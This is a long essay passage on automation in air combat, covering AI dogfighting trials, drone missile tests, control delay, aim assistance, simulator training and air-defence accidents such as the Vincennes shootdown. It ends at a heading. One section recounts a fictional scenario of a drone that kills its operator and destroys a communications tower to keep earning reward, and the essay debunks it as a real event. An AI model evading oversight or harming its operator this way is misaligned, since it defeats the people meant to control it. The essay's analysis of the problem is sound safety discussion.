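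The program first trained against easy, scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the engineers added harder opponents, including its own earlier versions, and made it face those that beat it most often. Each of the three policies took up to a month to train, and the policy that chose among them took up to a week. The finished program also defeated a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0, so Heron's result was not unique to its own software.

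DeMay and colleagues warn that added rewards can encourage behaviour the designers did not intend. Pope and colleagues found another problem when they moved their program to a different type of graphics processor. Its outputs changed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places, but the same problem could affect other such software if it is tested on one computer and flown on another.

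### What the 5–0 result left out

The simulation gave the programs the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and rates of rotation, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. In a real fight, the pilot or the aircraft's sensors may lose the opponent altogether. APL designed the simulator pilot's display to match the information the programs received, with gauges for range and closing speed and an enlarged outline of the enemy aircraft, so he was at less of a disadvantage than some critics suggest. But he still had to read the gauges and turn the figures into a movement of the stick, while the program could use all of them at every step.

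GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the other teams, points out that pilots rarely use the head-on attacks that won the contest. Hunt notes in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that Banger mostly tried to control the fight and avoided shots that would lose him energy and were unlikely to hit, while the program took every chance. Doing so carried no penalty in the simulation, but two real aircraft 500 feet apart and closing at 1,500 feet per second are a third of a second from collision. A commander might still accept that risk with a cheap, uncrewed aircraft, so the tactic could also have a use in real combat.

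The scoring rule also left out much of gunnery. A real F-16 pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target, but in AlphaDogfight both sides pointed the noses of their aircraft straight at the opponent.

Only one pilot took part, and he wore a headset that is not standard equipment for training fighter pilots. If he and the program had been equally good, and the fights independent, the program would have had about a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. Its five wins are reasonable evidence that it was better than him at this game, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against other pilots, or against him after a month of practice with its tactics. Banger said that the technology had shown it could think and react faster than a human "in a precise, pristine environment".

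Hunt notes that missiles, radar, wingmen, fuel worries, other threats and rules of engagement were also missing. There was only one other aircraft, and it was always an enemy.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

After the final, DARPA (2020) said its Air Combat Evolution programme would move to real aircraft and measure how much pilots trusted the software. The following year, Johns Hopkins APL reported that its team was supporting the next phase. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists among the partners two AlphaDogfight entrants, Lockheed Martin and EpiSci, and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021.

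The test aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. In September 2023 it flew dogfights over California against an ordinary F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over, but they did not need to during the dogfights. Neither aircraft fired a weapon, and DARPA did not say who won.

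These tests used real flights, which answers part of the criticism of AlphaDogfight. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which shows how much work is needed to go from winning in a simulator to flying safely near another aircraft. But the opponent was a colleague, and everyone knew in advance who it was and roughly where they would be.

Most air combat now begins beyond visual range, with radar and missiles. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German software company Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur program on a Gripen E, a single-seat fighter. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft through simulated missile fights and signalled when to fire. The pilot could take back control, and he decided whether to fire. The missiles were simulated on every flight, but the opponent on the third was a real Gripen D.

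Live missile shots by uncrewed aircraft followed within months. In November 2025 the Turkish company Baykar announced that its Kızılelma, a jet-powered combat drone, had used its own radar and a radar-guided missile to shoot down a jet-powered target. In December an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile. By Boeing's account, a crewed F/A-18F fighter tracked the target and shared the data, and the MQ-28 adjusted its position. The crew of an E-7A radar aircraft supervised the MQ-28 and authorised the shot.

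| Test | What the software did | Who authorised the weapon | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2023 | Flew the aircraft in a dogfight | Nobody, as there was no weapon | All shots |
| Centaur on Gripen E, 2025 | Flew the aircraft and advised when to fire | The pilot | Missiles |
| Kızılelma, 2025 | Unclear from public accounts | Unclear from public accounts | The enemy, played by a target drone |
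| MQ-28, 2025 | Flew the aircraft into position | The crew of the E-7A | The enemy, played by a target drone |

The two missile shots show that an uncrewed aircraft can carry a missile, bring it within range and hit a target. The organisers supplied the target in both tests, so neither shows how well the aircraft or its supervisors would tell an enemy from an airliner. Manufacturers also announce successes more readily than failures, and these accounts do not give a success rate.

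### Why delay favours software on board

A human pilot on the ground could fly an uncrewed fighter instead of software on board, but the pilot's commands take time to reach the aircraft, and the picture from the aircraft takes time to reach the pilot. Thirtyacre (2021), in *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*, measured how much these delays matter in a dogfight.

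Twenty-nine active-duty American fighter pilots flew a virtual-reality simulator against a computer opponent set to "expert". Thirtyacre delayed their control inputs by between 0 and 1.25 seconds. Each pilot flew 12 fights, one at each combination of six delays and two starting speeds (250 and 450 knots), in an order designed to spread the effects of practice evenly. Thirtyacre excluded one pilot who had repeatedly lost sight of the opponent and sometimes hit the ground.

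The score depended on the positions of the two aircraft at three moments late in each fight. A pilot scored 1 if his aircraft was directly behind his opponent's and pointed at it, and −1 if the positions were reversed.

| Delay (seconds) | Average score, fast start | Average score, slow start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
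| 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

A delay of a quarter of a second lowered the pilots' scores only slightly, and the drop could easily be due to chance. With a delay of three quarters of a second, they did clearly worse from either start. At 1.25 seconds their score had fallen by more than 70%, although on average they still did slightly better than the computer. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had trouble controlling the aircraft at all, and several hit the ground. A serving drone pilot told Thirtyacre that the round-trip delay on real operations is at most two seconds.

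Thirtyacre concludes that a pilot who suffers from delay should prefer a fast fight, because delay lowered scores less from the fast start than from the slow one. The average scores do not support this advice very well, because pilots still scored higher from the slow start at every delay except one second, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The aircraft in these fights turned at roughly 24° a second, so a command that arrives a second late is based on a nose position about 24° out of date. AlphaDogfight's scoring cone allowed an error of only 1°. The delay also keeps the pilot from seeing at once whether a correction has worked, so he adds more, and the aircraft overshoots when both corrections take effect. When onboard software issues a command every fiftieth of a second, the aircraft turns only about half a degree between commands.

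Delay matters much less for approving a long-range missile shot. Two formations approaching each other at 20 miles a minute close by a third of a mile in one second, which rarely changes whether the shot is a good idea. Engineers can therefore put the steering on board and leave the approval to someone far away, as in the MQ-28 test. In a gun attack, however, the chance to fire may last less than two seconds, and it will usually have passed before a distant supervisor can see it and reply. The supervisor would have to approve the target before the dogfight began and let the software choose when to fire.

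A remote supervisor's approval also depends on the radio link, which an enemy can jam. When the link fails, the aircraft must either hold its fire, which lets the enemy stop its attacks by jamming, or be allowed to fire without human approval. Better piloting software would not show which rule is better.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described to a conference in London what he later said was a thought experiment. In it, a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News reports presented this as the result of a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken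 and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, and the Air Force also denied that it had taken place.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, though people still repeat it as if it were. It does illustrate a real problem with reinforcement learning, which produces whatever behaviour earns the reward, as in the head-on attacks of Lockheed Martin's shooters. But nothing in AlphaDogfight resembled an attack on an operator, because the simulation contained no operator or orders.

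How the drone in the story gets permission to fire also matters for weapon design. If it may fire unless someone forbids it, it can score more points by silencing the operator. If it needs approval first, killing the operator doesn't help it score unless it can forge the approval. Engineers can guard against both risks by putting the weapon's lock outside the software that learns.

### Flying well and choosing whom to attack

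Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust its software to decide whether to launch weapons. A good flight is weak evidence for that view because it shows only that the software can control an aircraft near another one. Deciding whether to launch also requires identifying the other aircraft, knowing who else is nearby and determining whether the rules allow an attack, none of which the software had to do in its dogfights.

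Skill at dogfighting may conflict with skill at deciding whether to attack. A program gets better at dogfighting by taking every shot the rules reward, but a program that decides whether to attack would have to pass up some good shots because the target might be a friend. AlphaDogfight gave no credit for holding fire, so a program that had learned to do so would have lost.

Hunt adds that war involves deception, and that an enemy who understands how software perceives the world can exploit it. An opponent in a dogfight can mislead a program about where he is going, and in a wider battle also about who he is, for example by flying like an airliner. Human pilots make such mistakes too, so the risk of deception is a reason to test both and does not show that people would do better.

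Javorsek envisioned software handling the manoeuvring while people acted as "battle managers" who judged the enemy's intentions and the wider situation. This fits the evidence on flying and delay, but it depends on people doing the remaining job well. A pilot supervising several drones may have to check their proposed targets while flying his own aircraft.

Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tested part of this job with 40 military aircrew. The aircrew flew a low-level route for 15 minutes in a virtual-reality cockpit. Every 90 seconds, a display showed a target, a reference point and a statement, supposedly from a drone, about where one lay relative to the other. The aircrew had ten seconds to say whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were wrong.

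On the first flight they made errors in about half the cases, no better than chance. Eighteen of them then practised on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes, judging 160 statements and finding out each time whether they were right. When everyone flew again the next day, the trained group's error rate had fallen from 48% to 25%, while the others' had fallen from 51% to 43%. The trained group also answered faster, in 6.0 seconds on average compared with 7.1.

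The result suggests that training helps, though nobody tested whether the benefit lasted longer than a day. Even after training, participants were wrong about one statement in four. Before it, these aircrew would at first have passed or rejected the drones' reports almost at random, which is a concern if untrained crews are asked to approve them. The task was also narrower than approving an attack, because participants only judged directions on a display and could answer correctly without knowing what the target was.

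Unlike a dogfight, a contest that tested the choice of target would include hostile, friendly and civilian aircraft, some with broken transponders, and would add errors to the radar data. Both the pilot and the program would have to work out which aircraft were hostile. The organisers would count wrong shots and missed attackers separately, and give credit for shots rightly withheld. To find out what the human adds, they would run the same scenarios with a pilot alone, a program alone, and a program that needs a pilot's approval.

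## When a flight simulator or combat game should keep manual targeting

The right targeting setting depends on what the simulator is for. Someone playing for fun should usually choose the target and fire manually, with as much help in aiming as they like. A trainee pilot needs the same mix of manual and automatic steps as in the aircraft he will fly. A trainee supervisor of automated weapons can leave the aiming to the computer but has to practise identifying targets. Researchers should automate the tasks they are not studying.

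Manual control contributes something different at each step:

| Purpose | Selecting the target | Aiming | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Gives the player the tactical decision; without it he carries out the computer's plan | Tests hand and eye; help lets unequal players compete | Makes the result the player's own; without it he is watching |
| Training a pilot | Practises identification and priorities | Builds skill with the aircraft's own sight, unless the simulator does more than the aircraft | Practises judging range and holding fire |
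| Training a supervisor | Practises checking the computer and taking over when it fails | Adds little, because the real weapon aims itself | Practises approving, refusing and stopping shots in time |
| Research | Reveals how well people choose | Adds differences in hand skill that can hide differences in judgement | Reveals whether people act on their judgement in time |

### Aim assistance in shooting games

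The evidence on play comes mainly from first-person shooters, in which the player sees through a character's eyes and aims by moving a crosshair. *Aim Assistance in Video Games* (2026) names the main challenge for online games of this type as keeping matches balanced and enjoyable when players differ in skill and use different controls. Vicencio-Moreira (2016), in *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games*, built a shooter of near-commercial quality and ran five studies with it. He began with five aids:

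- Target lock fixes the crosshair on a target.
- Bullet magnetism bends the shot towards a nearby target.
- An area cursor in effect fires a wider bullet.
- Sticky targets slow the crosshair as it passes over them.
- Target gravity pulls the crosshair towards the nearest target.

In a simple shooting gallery with 12 players, every aid except gravity raised the share of shots that hit. Vicencio-Moreira then had 16 other players fight through a building with 12 enemies, who moved and fired back, and 8 friendly turtles, which the players had to avoid shooting. Only target lock still helped on every objective measure, and players noticed it more than any other aid. Players died fewer times with bullet magnetism. In a third study, with 15 players and a shorter course, bullet magnetism was the best aid when there were no turtles, and players hardly noticed it.

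The two aids that changed the crosshair's movement, gravity and sticky targets, did badly in the more realistic studies. From watching players and hearing their comments, Vicencio-Moreira concluded that gravity could drag the crosshair to a friendly turtle or the wrong enemy, so that players had to fight the aid. An aiming aid can therefore take over part of choosing the target. Bullet magnetism and the area cursor acted only after the player had fired, which may be why they caused less conflict. But Vicencio-Moreira did not measure shots at the turtles, so we can't tell from his results which aid was safest for friendly targets.

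Better aim did not at first produce closer matches. In the fourth study, ten novices each played against an expert, and players received more help the further they fell behind. The area cursor improved accuracy, but neither it nor bullet magnetism significantly narrowed the gap in scores. Novices got lost, while experts learned the map and collected health packs after each fight.

For the last study, Vicencio-Moreira made the aids stronger, removed the health packs and gave both players a small map showing where their opponent was. Fifteen pairs, each with a stronger and a weaker player, played five-minute matches. One new version kept bullet magnetism on for 30 seconds after the weaker player caught up. Another, the combined version, also marked each player's position on the other's screen and changed how much damage shots did. At its strongest, it let the weaker player kill with two body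 shots and survive about 50.

| | No help | Area cursor | Bullet magnetism | Magnetism with delay | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won by the weaker player | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average changes of lead per match | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weaker players who called the match fair (of 15) | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Stronger players who called it fair (of 15) | 11 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

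All the aids except the area cursor narrowed the gap in scores, mainly between novices and experts. The stronger player still won most matches, but both players enjoyed the closer ones more, and the weaker players felt more competent. Fifteen stronger players are too few to rule out some resentment, and they knew only that some rounds might include help. Players who compete for months and then learn that their opponents have stronger bullets may be less forgiving.

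These results support optional aiming help in casual games, especially when friends of unequal skill play together. They do not support automatic target selection, which Vicencio-Moreira never tested separately. They may also apply poorly to flight simulators, because players often want to learn the aircraft's procedures and automating them would remove part of the appeal.

### Separate settings in DCS World

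DCS World, the detailed simulator for which Heatblur made its F-4, lets players simplify some steps and leave the others as they are. Its "game avionics" option replaces the radar procedure with a simple overhead picture and lets the player lock the nearest aircraft with a key. Players can also turn on labels that show each aircraft's type and distance beside it, coloured by side. Mission builders can impose some of these settings on everyone who plays their missions.

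Labels remove more judgement than a simplified radar does. A player with a simplified radar and no labels still has to work out whether an aircraft with a silent transponder is an enemy. With labels, he can read the answer, even if he operates the radar realistically. Automatically locking the nearest aircraft can also remove a decision, if the player fires at whatever the computer has locked.

Designers should offer separate settings for operating sensors, identifying aircraft and aiming, because a single "realism" setting hides the differences between these tasks. They should also tell the player which settings reveal whether an aircraft is hostile. A beginner could then use a simplified radar and still have to tell an airliner from a hostile aircraft.

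### From the simulator to the bombing range

For pilots, the important test is whether practice in a simulator improves their performance in an aircraft. Gray and Fuller (1977), in *Effects of Simulator Training and Platform Motion on Air-to-Surface Weapons Delivery Training*, tested this with 24 newly qualified US Air Force pilots. Sixteen had eight one-hour sessions of simulated dive-bombing, half of them with the simulator's moving platform on and half with it off, and the other eight had none. Each pilot then made two flights in an F-5B jet and tried to drop 12 practice bombs on a real range.

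A bomb qualified if it landed within 105 feet of the target in a shallow dive or 140 feet in a steeper one. The pilots without simulator practice qualified with 27% of their bombs, compared with 43% for those who trained with the simulator's platform moving and 44% for those who trained with it still. Simulator practice also reduced the average miss by about a quarter. Platform motion, an expensive form of realism, made no detectable difference in this task.

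Gray and Fuller gave the other eight pilots no extra training, so the experiment supports eight extra hours in a simulator over none, but it can't show whether eight hours of other instruction would have worked as well. Instructors also froze simulated attacks to point out mistakes, replayed the attacks, and put students straight back at the start of the dive, none of which they could do in an aircraft. Some of the benefit probably came from this teaching.

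Pilots also have to learn to survive while attacking. *Surface-Attack Mission Simulation* (Martin and Lidderdale, 1983) describes an experiment in which seven A-10 pilots each flew 20 simulated attacks on a defended tank. Their attacks improved markedly within the first ten attempts, but their defence improved only in the last ten, so ten attempts would not have been enough training. In another experiment it describes, A-10 pilots who had practised for two hours in a simulated battle later survived significantly more of their missions at Red Flag, a large American combat exercise, than pilots who had not.

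In Martin and Lidderdale's own study, sixteen experienced pilots planned and flew attacks on a building guarded by missiles and guns. Bombing and survival both improved over eight attempts. None of the pilots followed his plan in the first four attempts, which suggests that pilots need to practice making a plan and carrying it out under fire together. But all the attempts took place in the simulator, and the study had no comparison group.

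### Practising with the wrong aids, or too rarely

A trainee who practises with an aid that his aircraft lacks may learn to follow the aid instead of judging the target. Studies of motor learning give some reason for this worry, since people who practise with constant guidance often do worse without it than their practice scores suggest. A pilot who had always used the F-16's most advanced gunsight, for example, might have little idea how far ahead of a target to aim if his radar failed.

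The opposite mistake is to train without aids that the aircraft has. Trainees then spend hours on work that a computer will do for them, and never learn the computer's faults, such as how an older F-16 sight jumps after the radar locks. The Air Force had a version of this problem with the B-52 bomber. In Halldale's *US Air Force Training Effort Bridges Simulator Gap*, Lieutenant Colonel Michael DeVita, who helped lead its training unit, said that the Air Force had modified the aircraft but not the simulator, so his instructors had to keep compensating for the differences.

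Neither the bombing experiment nor the B-52 example measures how much harm a wrong aid does. Gray and Fuller gave all their simulator students the same simple optical sight. Their simulator flew like a T-37, a slower trainer, and some students thought they had bombed worse in the F-5B because they had not fully readjusted. The group still did much better than the pilots without simulator practice, so a simulator can be useful without fully matching the aircraft. Matching the aircraft probably matters more for a gunsight than for a moving platform, because the pilot acts on what the sight shows.

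The safest lesson plan starts with the aids trainees will have in flight and then simulates the failure of those aids. If their aircraft can lose its radar, trainees should practise with the radar off and know beforehand which attacks are practice for emergencies.

There is little evidence on how often pilots need such practice. Martin and Lidderdale considered a major exercise every 12 to 20 months too infrequent to maintain a high level of proficiency, but this was a judgement, as they did not measure how fast the skill faded. They also complained that a pilot might learn in a debriefing that he had been shot down three hours earlier, when he could no longer remember much of what he had been thinking. A training unit could find its own interval by retesting different pilots after one, three and six months, and scheduling practice before scores usually fall below its standard.

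### Preparing someone to supervise

A supervisor of an automated missile battery doesn't need manual aiming skill, and time spent steering a simulated missile would leave less time for identifying aircraft. But if the computer also does all the identifying during training, the supervisor may never learn what evidence it uses to label aircraft, or what it leaves out.

He should therefore begin by identifying some aircraft himself and finding out quickly whether he was right. The volunteers in the 1985 air-defence experiment learned from this kind of feedback that an aircraft's position was useful, although the computer did not use it. In a study by Hurault and colleagues, 45 minutes of practice halved the errors aircrew made when checking a drone's reports. Neither experiment compared supervisors who had first worked by hand with others who had only checked a computer, so the benefit of starting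 by hand is plausible but unproven.

After that, the trainee should work with the computer he will supervise, including its mistakes. Early lessons should include many mistakes so that he gets practice catching them. Later lessons should include about as many as he will meet on duty, because a trainee who has seen the computer fail on every third aircraft may go on rejecting good advice. The instructor should tell him when the error rate changes.

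### One base-defence mission, four versions

Suppose two fighters and a missile battery defend an airbase. Four bombers and six decoys, which are small unarmed drones that look like bombers on radar, approach at 480 knots. An airliner with a broken transponder is flying through the same area. The defenders detect all eleven aircraft 80 nautical miles out, and the bombers can release their weapons 10 nautical miles from the base, which gives the defenders eight and three quarter minutes.

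Each fighter has four long-range missiles and the battery has four more. The rules call for two missiles per target, so the defenders can attack six aircraft. Someone who chose six of the eleven aircraft at random would attack 2.2 bombers on average and fire at the airliner 55% of the time.

The mission has to let a careful player find the right answer. The airliner's crew will answer a radio call, but may take a minute. A fighter's camera can distinguish a decoy from a bomber at close range, but flying that close takes the fighter away from other targets. The designer should also vary the mission, leaving the airliner out of some runs and sending a bomber along the airliner's route in others. Otherwise players will soon learn to spare whichever aircraft flies highest.

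| Version | Who selects | Who aims | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Player, for both fighters and the battery | Computer, or the player if he wants the full radar procedure | Player |
| Pilot's lesson | Student, within the controller's orders | Student, with exactly the aids in his aircraft | Student |
| Supervisor's lesson | Battery's computer proposes; student accepts or refuses | Computer | Computer, after approval in some runs and unless vetoed in others |
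| Experiment | Person alone, computer with a person's approval, or computer alone | Computer in every condition | Person in the first condition, computer in the others |

In the game, the player flies one fighter, directs the other and gives the battery its targets. The screen doesn't show which aircraft are hostile until someone has identified them. In the pilot's lesson, an instructor controls the battery, and the student has to search, lock the radar, judge the range and keep the lock until the missile arrives. In the supervisor's lesson, a program flies the fighters, and the battery must avoid shooting them as well as the airliner. The computer labels the airliner hostile in some runs. In a few runs it stops working halfway through, and the student has to identify the remaining aircraft by hand.

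Every condition in the experiment has the same radar data and missiles. The experiment could also include screening, which held up best at high load in 1985.

### Scoring shots that nobody should fire

A mission that awards points only for bombers destroyed teaches players to fire at anything that might be one. Let M be the penalty for letting a bomber through, W the penalty for shooting at the airliner, and p the probability that an aircraft is a bomber and not the airliner. By the same weighing of costs that sets a detector's best threshold, a player with plenty of missiles that are certain to hit should fire only when

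p > W/(W + M)

With M at 10 points and W at 90, the player should be at least 90% sure before firing. If both are 10, he needs to be only 50% sure. If W is zero, he should fire at everything, so a designer who leaves out the penalty has in effect chosen a reckless rule of engagement.

The game should credit a player for refusing to shoot the airliner only if he could have fired, had looked at the evidence and held back, or if he rejected the computer's proposal to fire. Otherwise, a player who fell asleep would get credit too. The credit encourages players to identify aircraft, whereas a penalty alone might teach them to avoid every doubtful one. Rejecting a shot at a bomber is a missed attack, even if it looked cautious. Shooting a decoy wastes two missiles, but it should not count as a wrongful shot because nobody is on board.

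The four versions should use these counts differently. The game can combine them into one score, show it immediately and end the mission if the airliner is hit. The pilot's instructor also needs to know whether the student kept the lock, fired within range and left enough missiles for the remaining bombers. For the supervisor, the most useful figures are the share of the computer's errors he corrected, the share of its correct answers he changed to wrong ones, and the number of aircraft he never reached. A single total might not show that a student stopped every bomber by approving everything the computer proposed.

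Researchers will need many runs to compare rates of wrongful shots. If people fire at the airliner 5% of the time, twenty independent runs have a 36% chance of including no such shot. Researchers would need about 435 runs with each arrangement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate at the usual significance level. Putting several civilian aircraft in each run would reduce that number but make the sky less realistic.

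### The case against manual targeting by default

Manual targeting can reward fast hands more than good judgement. According to *FirstPersonScience* (2022), when two players in a shooter are otherwise equally placed, the first to fire accurately enough to hit will win. A player who pauses to check his target may lose to one who doesn't. *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* points out that the need for fast, precise finger movements also excludes some people altogether, especially those with disabilities of the arms and hands.

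Manual targeting can also misrepresent modern combat. Many missiles steer themselves. According to Halldale, a B-52 crew can receive a target's coordinates by satellite, enter them into the aircraft's system and launch a missile from hundreds of miles away. A simulator that made this crew find its own target would give it someone else's job. Paul and colleagues recommend leaving immediate, time-critical actions such as motor control to AI, and keeping people central to trade-offs such as safety against efficiency. On that view, a game that keeps players busy with the radar trains them in the part of the job most likely to be automated.

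Most of these objections are to manual aiming, however, and a player can select a target and order the shot from a menu, without aiming or needing quick fingers. If wrongful shots count against the score, players who check their targets are also no longer at a disadvantage. Where crews still work the radar by hand, as in the F-15C mission that Houck and colleagues analysed, automating it would make the simulation less accurate. The B-52 is an exception, because in a faithful simulation its crew has little say in selecting targets. A designer who wants a player to choose targets in that mission should let someone play the officer at the operations centre who chooses them.

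For players in general, the default should be manual target selection and firing, with optional help in aiming. This recommendation rests more on reasoning than on experiment. Vicencio-Moreira varied aiming help, damage and information about the opponent's position, but not whether the player or the computer chose the target. Gray and Fuller compared simulator practice with none, and neither they nor Martin and Lidderdale compared manual with automated targeting. A direct test could give three groups equal hours of practice, one working manually throughout, one with automatic aiming only, and one checking a computer's choices. All three would then defend the base in the same mission, first with the computer working and then without it.

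## The record of automatic weapons in service

Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 armed forces have fielded weapons that can find a target and fire at it by themselves since the early 1980s. Real engagements can't be repeated with different crews to compare them, so most of the detailed evidence from real weapons comes from official inquiries into accidents. In the best documented of these accidents, a person decided to fire.

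### Four air defences and their modes

Phalanx, the gun that protects ships at close range, has its own radar and assesses threats by their speed and path. It does not send an IFF query. In manual mode it finds and tracks the target, and an operator presses a button to fire. In automatic mode it fires at anything that meets its settings unless someone stops it. A crew can also turn on "hold fire", which keeps the gun from firing while it is in automatic mode. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

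Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. The ship's crew can write rules in advance for labelling or engaging tracks that meet certain conditions. At the most automatic setting, the ship fires according to those rules unless someone intervenes. Under manual control, several people have to act. On the *Vincennes*, an officer ordered the engagement, a missile supervisor asked him to confirm it and pressed a "firing authorize" button, and the captain turned a key.

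Patriot's computer classifies a radar track from its flight path and its reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, then shows the operator a symbol for that classification. In semi-automatic mode, the operator decides whether to launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless the operator stops it.

Identifying targets is easier for Israel's Iron Dome, which was built to stop short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. In most public descriptions, a soldier authorises the interceptor launch within seconds, but they include little about how often soldiers refuse.

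| System | Who detects | Who identifies | Manual firing | Automatic firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Gun's own radar | Gun, from speed and path | Operator presses the button | Gun fires unless stopped |
| Aegis | Ship's radar, and other ships and aircraft by data link | Operators, with help from IFF and preset rules | Captain and crew act together | Ship fires by preset rules unless stopped |
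| Patriot | Battery's radar | Computer, from flight path and IFF | Operator approves the launch | Computer launches unless stopped |
| Iron Dome | Battery's radar | Computer, from the predicted point of impact | Soldier authorises the launch | Details not public |

A Patriot operator who approves each launch and a Phalanx operator who presses the button are both in the loop, but neither has identified the target. On an Aegis ship under manual control, people do much of the identification.

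### From the *Stark* to the *Vincennes*

Human control can also fail because nobody fires. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, and its two Exocet missiles killed 37 sailors. The crew did not fire at the aircraft or the missiles, and the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, so it could not fire automatically. Automatic mode might have protected the ship, but the gun was near the stern, and the ship's structure blocked part of its view.

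After the attack on the *Stark*, the US military gave its captains in the Gulf revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. It also warned airlines that aircraft that did not answer radio challenges might be at risk. In signal detection terms, the new rules lowered the threshold for firing without making crews better at telling an attacker from an airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense lists the *Stark* attack among the influences on the captain of the *Vincennes* a little over a year later.

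On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later the ship's missiles destroyed the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The inquiry compared the ship's data tapes with what its crew had reported or remembered:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
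|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Also Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | A steady climb, to about 13,000 feet when the ship fired | A descent over the last miles; several people recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing, to about 450 knots |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, between three and four miles from its centre line | Away from the centre line and apparently turning to attack |

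Any aircraft can reply to an IFF query in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The operator who reported the Mode II reply had aimed his query at the airliner as it left the airport. The query had to be adjusted by hand to follow a moving target, and he did not adjust it for almost 90 seconds, so it kept reaching the airport after the airliner had left. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large display.

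Reports that the aircraft was descending reached the captain 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. They came mainly from an operator who repeated his warnings whenever there was a gap in the talk on the ship's internal circuit, and who was eventually shouting. The operator's own console showed the aircraft climbing. The investigators suggested that he might have read out the range as if it were the height. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit.

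The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation. The airliner was first labelled track 4474, but the computer changed its number to 4131 after matching it with a track from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*. When the captain asked about 4474, he was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots, but the computer had by then given that number to an American jet. The 1988 investigators had ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out the captain having asked about the old number. Their timeline shows track 4474 about two minutes before the launch as an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The match in speed supports this account, though it doesn't explain why one operator kept announcing a descent.

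The display made these mistakes harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain could not show changes in altitude, and he did not usually check the small readout that could. His air-warfare officer had the same readout in front of him but did not check it because, he said, he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, although some accounts say that it did and that the crew overruled it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar could not show operators an aircraft's size. Aegis had correctly recorded the climb and the civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft also sometimes used Mode III and followed airline routes. The inquiry said only that the captain might not have fired if he had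 relied on the system's data alone. Kahn and colleagues describe a crew that rejected correct information, which is only partly right because the officers who mattered most never looked at that information.

Crowe doubted that the errors changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have carried the label "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner, because the crew was treating an unidentified aircraft as an enemy until proven otherwise. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Both men nevertheless approved the findings, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense promised changes to the displays and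 psychological testing for Aegis operators.

The crew's recent experience also suggested, wrongly, that the aircraft was military. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. But airliners were common in the area, and ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, including Flight 655, which took off 27 minutes late.

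The captain of the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it emitted no military radar signals. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he thought it was an airliner but did not tell the crew of the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that their Aegis radar gave them a better picture than he had.

### A Patriot crew accepts the computer's label

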